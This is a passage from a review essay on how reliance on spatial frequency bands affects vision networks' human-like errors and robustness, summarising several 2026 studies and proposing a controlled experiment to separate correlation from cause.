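A filter in front of a finished network is a cleaner manipulation, because the weights stay the same. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, used one to ask whether a network makes the same mistakes as people. They measured this by error consistency,

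$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which the network and a person are both right or both wrong, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. If both are right 80% of the time, chance alone gives agreement on 68% of images, so agreement on 78% would give a κ of about 0.31.

Wolff and colleagues tested a large CLIP-type transformer on distorted photographs, sketches and silhouettes that people had seen for a fifth of a second. Blurring the images first raised the model's error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37 and also raised its shape bias. Shrinking the images to 64×64 pixels and enlarging them again instead gave 0.35. The previous record was 0.31, held by Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier, and researchers had credited its training to generate images. Imagen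 shrinks its input to 64×64 pixels, and Wolff and colleagues attribute most of its advantage to that step.

The frequencies that reach a network therefore affect which images it gets wrong. But error consistency rises when a network fails on the same images as people, and people find many of these images hard. The metric does not measure accuracy. Too much blur lowered the agreement again.

*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similarly direct link in two sizes of one model that processes images and text. The study estimated how sensitive each model was to contrast at different frequencies, then removed one band at a time from the test images, adjusting the filters so that each removed the same amount of variance. Accuracy fell most when the filter removed the band where sensitivity peaked. A frequency explanation is most likely to succeed in a case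 like this, where the shift is itself a frequency filter, whereas renditions and new backgrounds change much more than one band.

### Steering networks towards a band

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of cause and effect. The study started from networks that earlier researchers had trained both to classify images and to match brain scans of people looking at pictures. Each network matched one of seven successive regions of the human visual system, and networks matched to later regions resisted adversarial attacks better. One explanation was that training on brain data leads networks to use lower frequencies. The study measured only resistance to attacks, so it does not bear directly on fog, new backgrounds or renditions.

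To estimate which frequencies each network used, Shao and colleagues attacked it and took the power spectrum of the image changes that fooled it. This measures sensitivity, though they call it reliance. Networks matched to later regions were more sensitive below 3.5 cycles per image and between 28 and 56 cycles, and less sensitive between 56 and 112. Earlier work found that people recognise objects by depending on the 28-to-56 band, which Shao and colleagues call the "human channel".

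Across the networks, the rank correlation between robustness and the share of attack power in the human channel was 0.98. The correlation was 0.87 for the share below 3.5 cycles and −0.81 for the share in the highest band. Taken alone, these correlations suggest that frequency explains robustness almost completely.

Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to favour each band. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phases of all frequencies outside the chosen band, which preserves the power spectrum but destroys the pattern. They confirmed that sensitivity had moved to the intended band and trained each kind of network from five random starting points.

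Favouring the human channel made networks less robust than the baseline, and favouring it more strongly reduced robustness further. Favouring frequencies below 3.5 cycles improved robustness slightly at best, even though sensitivity shifted much further than it had in the brain-matched networks. Favouring both bands came closest to the profile of the brain-matched networks, but it also reduced robustness.

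Shao and colleagues also scrambled only the human channel. Robustness fell, but by less than when they scrambled the band below 3.5 cycles. Networks steered by frequency were hardly more similar to the brain than ordinary ones. They conclude that the frequency shift is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations.

*Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a conference summary of the work, reports no gain in robustness under any condition. It used filtering and added noise to steer the networks. The longer study found small gains with phase scrambling but no advantage from filtering. The size of the low-frequency benefit therefore depends on the method, but in neither version does it explain the robustness of the brain-matched networks.

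This case shows that a correlation across networks can prove little. The rank correlation for the human channel was nearly perfect, but the same bias was harmful when the researchers produced it directly.

### Losses and teachers that discourage fine detail

*Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* adds a loss to the first three convolutional layers of a ResNet-18 that compares an image with its blurred copy, to improve robustness to image changes. The loss raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by 0.3 points but lowered it on clean images from 84.8% to 84.2%. On five kinds of blur, accuracy rose by an average of 1.9 points.

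The network's lower accuracy on noisy images came almost entirely from impulse noise, which sets random pixels to black or white. Accuracy on impulse noise fell from 53.4% to 45.9%, while accuracy on the other kinds of noise barely changed. The same study also tried a loss that has no frequency term and pulls together the features of images from the same class. It did better, reaching 86.2% on clean images and 69.1% on corrupted ones, compared with the baseline's 68.3% on corrupted images. Both losses improved accuracy on corrupted images by less than one point, and the baseline is far less accurate than a well-trained ResNet-18, so neither result is strong evidence about frequency.

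In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a ResNet-34 on ordinary photographs, with part of its loss penalizing differences from a teacher network's predictions. The teacher had been trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet pictures shown on a monitor. An event camera records only changes in brightness, so its recordings show outlines more reliably than surfaces and gave the teacher little information about texture.

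They compared it with ResNet-34s trained in other ways. One learned from a teacher that saw only edge maps, and another from a teacher trained on simulated event data made from ordinary images. The noise in the table is confined to a band near the highest frequency.

| Training | Clean ImageNet | Points lost under high-frequency noise | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 29.6 | 23.7% |
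| Event-camera teacher | 69.7% | 12.2 | 28.1% |
| Outline teacher | 71.1% | 35.5 | 27.9% |
| Imitation-event teacher | 71.8% | 10.7 | 20.5% |
| Adversarial training | 66.0% | 1.5 | 21.3% |
| Noise added to training images | 74.4% | 16.2 | 25.4% |
| Ordinary and repainted images | 72.2% | 10.3 | 30.8% |

The student of the event-camera teacher lost 12.2 points under the noise, while the ordinary network lost 29.6, but the student started 4.2 points lower on clean images. When Kihara and colleagues retrained both networks with a longer, more modern recipe, which gave a stronger baseline, the student lost only about 4 points fewer than the ordinary network under noise.

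Across the seven networks, resistance to high-frequency noise was nearly unrelated to accuracy on sketches, with a rank correlation of about −0.14. Adversarial training gave by far the best resistance but a lower sketch score than ordinary training, while the student of the outline teacher was the most damaged by noise but did well on sketches. If reliance on fine detail caused both failures, training methods that fixed one should have helped with the other.

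The event-distilled student kept more of its accuracy than the ordinary network under JPEG compression, but less under severe pixelation, which breaks up outlines. Kihara and colleagues attribute the student's behaviour to a greater reliance on edges. Edges contain all frequencies, so this explanation is not simply a preference for one frequency band.

### The same filter on different datasets

In *Feature-Spectral Fragility in Segmentation*, Kashyap (2026) studied networks that outline an object in a medical image. Kashyap trained a CNN, a transformer and a state-space model on images of bowel polyps and skin lesions, then removed fine variation from their internal feature maps with a low-pass filter at a quarter of the frequency range. The score was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect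 match.

When a filter removed detail from the polyp images, the CNN's score fell from 0.96 to zero, the state-space model's by 73% and the transformer's by 31%. On skin lesions, the same filter lowered the CNN's score by 9%, the state-space model's by 10% and the transformer's by under 1%. For every architecture, the difference between datasets was larger than chance would explain. The CNN and the transformer each kept the same design and nearly the same training on both datasets, so the effect of losing detail depends largely on the data and the task.

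Filtering the polyp images themselves did far less damage, between 1% and 20%. Training the state-space model on images with altered frequencies cut the damage from input filtering from 6.2% to 1.1%, but left the damage from feature filtering at 73%. A network's response to image frequencies is therefore a poor measure of how much it depends on variation within its feature maps. A fall to exactly zero also suggests that the filter broke the network by putting its layers into states that never occurred in training, which would make the fall weak evidence of what the network relied on. The study trained each network once and tested it on 62 polyp images and 260 lesion images.

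### Training that starts with low frequencies

Training schedules that present low frequencies first were designed to speed up training, but they also test the gradient starvation account. A network trained only on low frequencies at first should rely more heavily on low-frequency features than one trained on all frequencies from the start. If those features then reduce the gradient that high-frequency features receive, the final network should perform worse, especially on foggy images.

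Training on low frequencies first did not reduce accuracy in Wang, Yue and colleagues' EfficientTrain++, and the model trained this way in *FastDINOv2* became more robust to fog and similar changes. Early training on low frequencies can therefore make a network more robust to changes in those frequencies, at least on photographs of objects.

This does not refute Şirin and colleagues. FastDINOv2 trains without labels, and the starvation argument depends on a loss that shrinks once the network fits the labels. EfficientTrain++ also changes the strength of the image distortions during training, which could make up for any harm. And in photographs of objects, unlike close-ups of fabric or ground, average colour may not be an easy shortcut. Training on the ground-surface images with a low-frequency-first schedule would be an easy way to test this.

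### What a decisive experiment would look like

An experiment combining Shao and colleagues' interventions with the range of tests in Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison could settle the question. It would train a single architecture on ImageNet many times, each time making one frequency band unreliable by scrambling its phases in a share of the training images. Reasonable bands would be below 3.5, 3.5 to 28, 28 to 56, and 56 to 112 cycles. Average colour has no phase to scramble, so it would need separate runs in which images swap average colours at random.

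Each run would need a control that scrambles randomly chosen frequencies with the same total power, to separate the effect of losing a band from the effect of training on damaged images. Four bands, two strengths and five random initializations would require 40 networks, plus 40 controls.

For each network, one would measure its reliance on each band by removing the band from ordinary test images, and then its accuracy on fog, noise, renditions and sketches. More accurate networks do better on most shifted images anyway, so the quantity to explain is the accuracy beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts:

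$$E = A_{\text{OOD}} - (\alpha + \beta A_{\text{ID}}),$$

where $A_{\text{ID}}$ and $A_{\text{OOD}}$ are accuracies on ordinary and shifted images, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from a line fitted to networks trained without scrambling.

Under the low-frequency account, $E$ should rise in fog when a network relies less on the lowest band, and under the high-frequency account, it should rise under noise when a network relies less on the highest band. Differences among ordinary networks also predict the size of each effect. For example, if 10 points more reliance on the lowest band goes with a 5-point lower $E$ in fog, training that cuts this reliance by 10 points should raise $E$ by about 5 points. If $E$ does not rise, reliance on the band is correlated with the failure but does not cause it. Testing this on new backgrounds would require repeating the experiment on NICO++, with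 some backgrounds held out of training.

A smaller version could test frequency shortcuts on ImageNet-10. One would find the frequencies that identify zebras, retrain the network on images whose content at those frequencies comes from a random class, and test it on paintings and toys of all ten classes. If the shortcut had kept the network from learning other features, accuracy should rise more on painted zebras than on painted animals whose identifying frequencies were left unchanged. The search would also have to measure the false positive rate, to exclude classes like the window screen.
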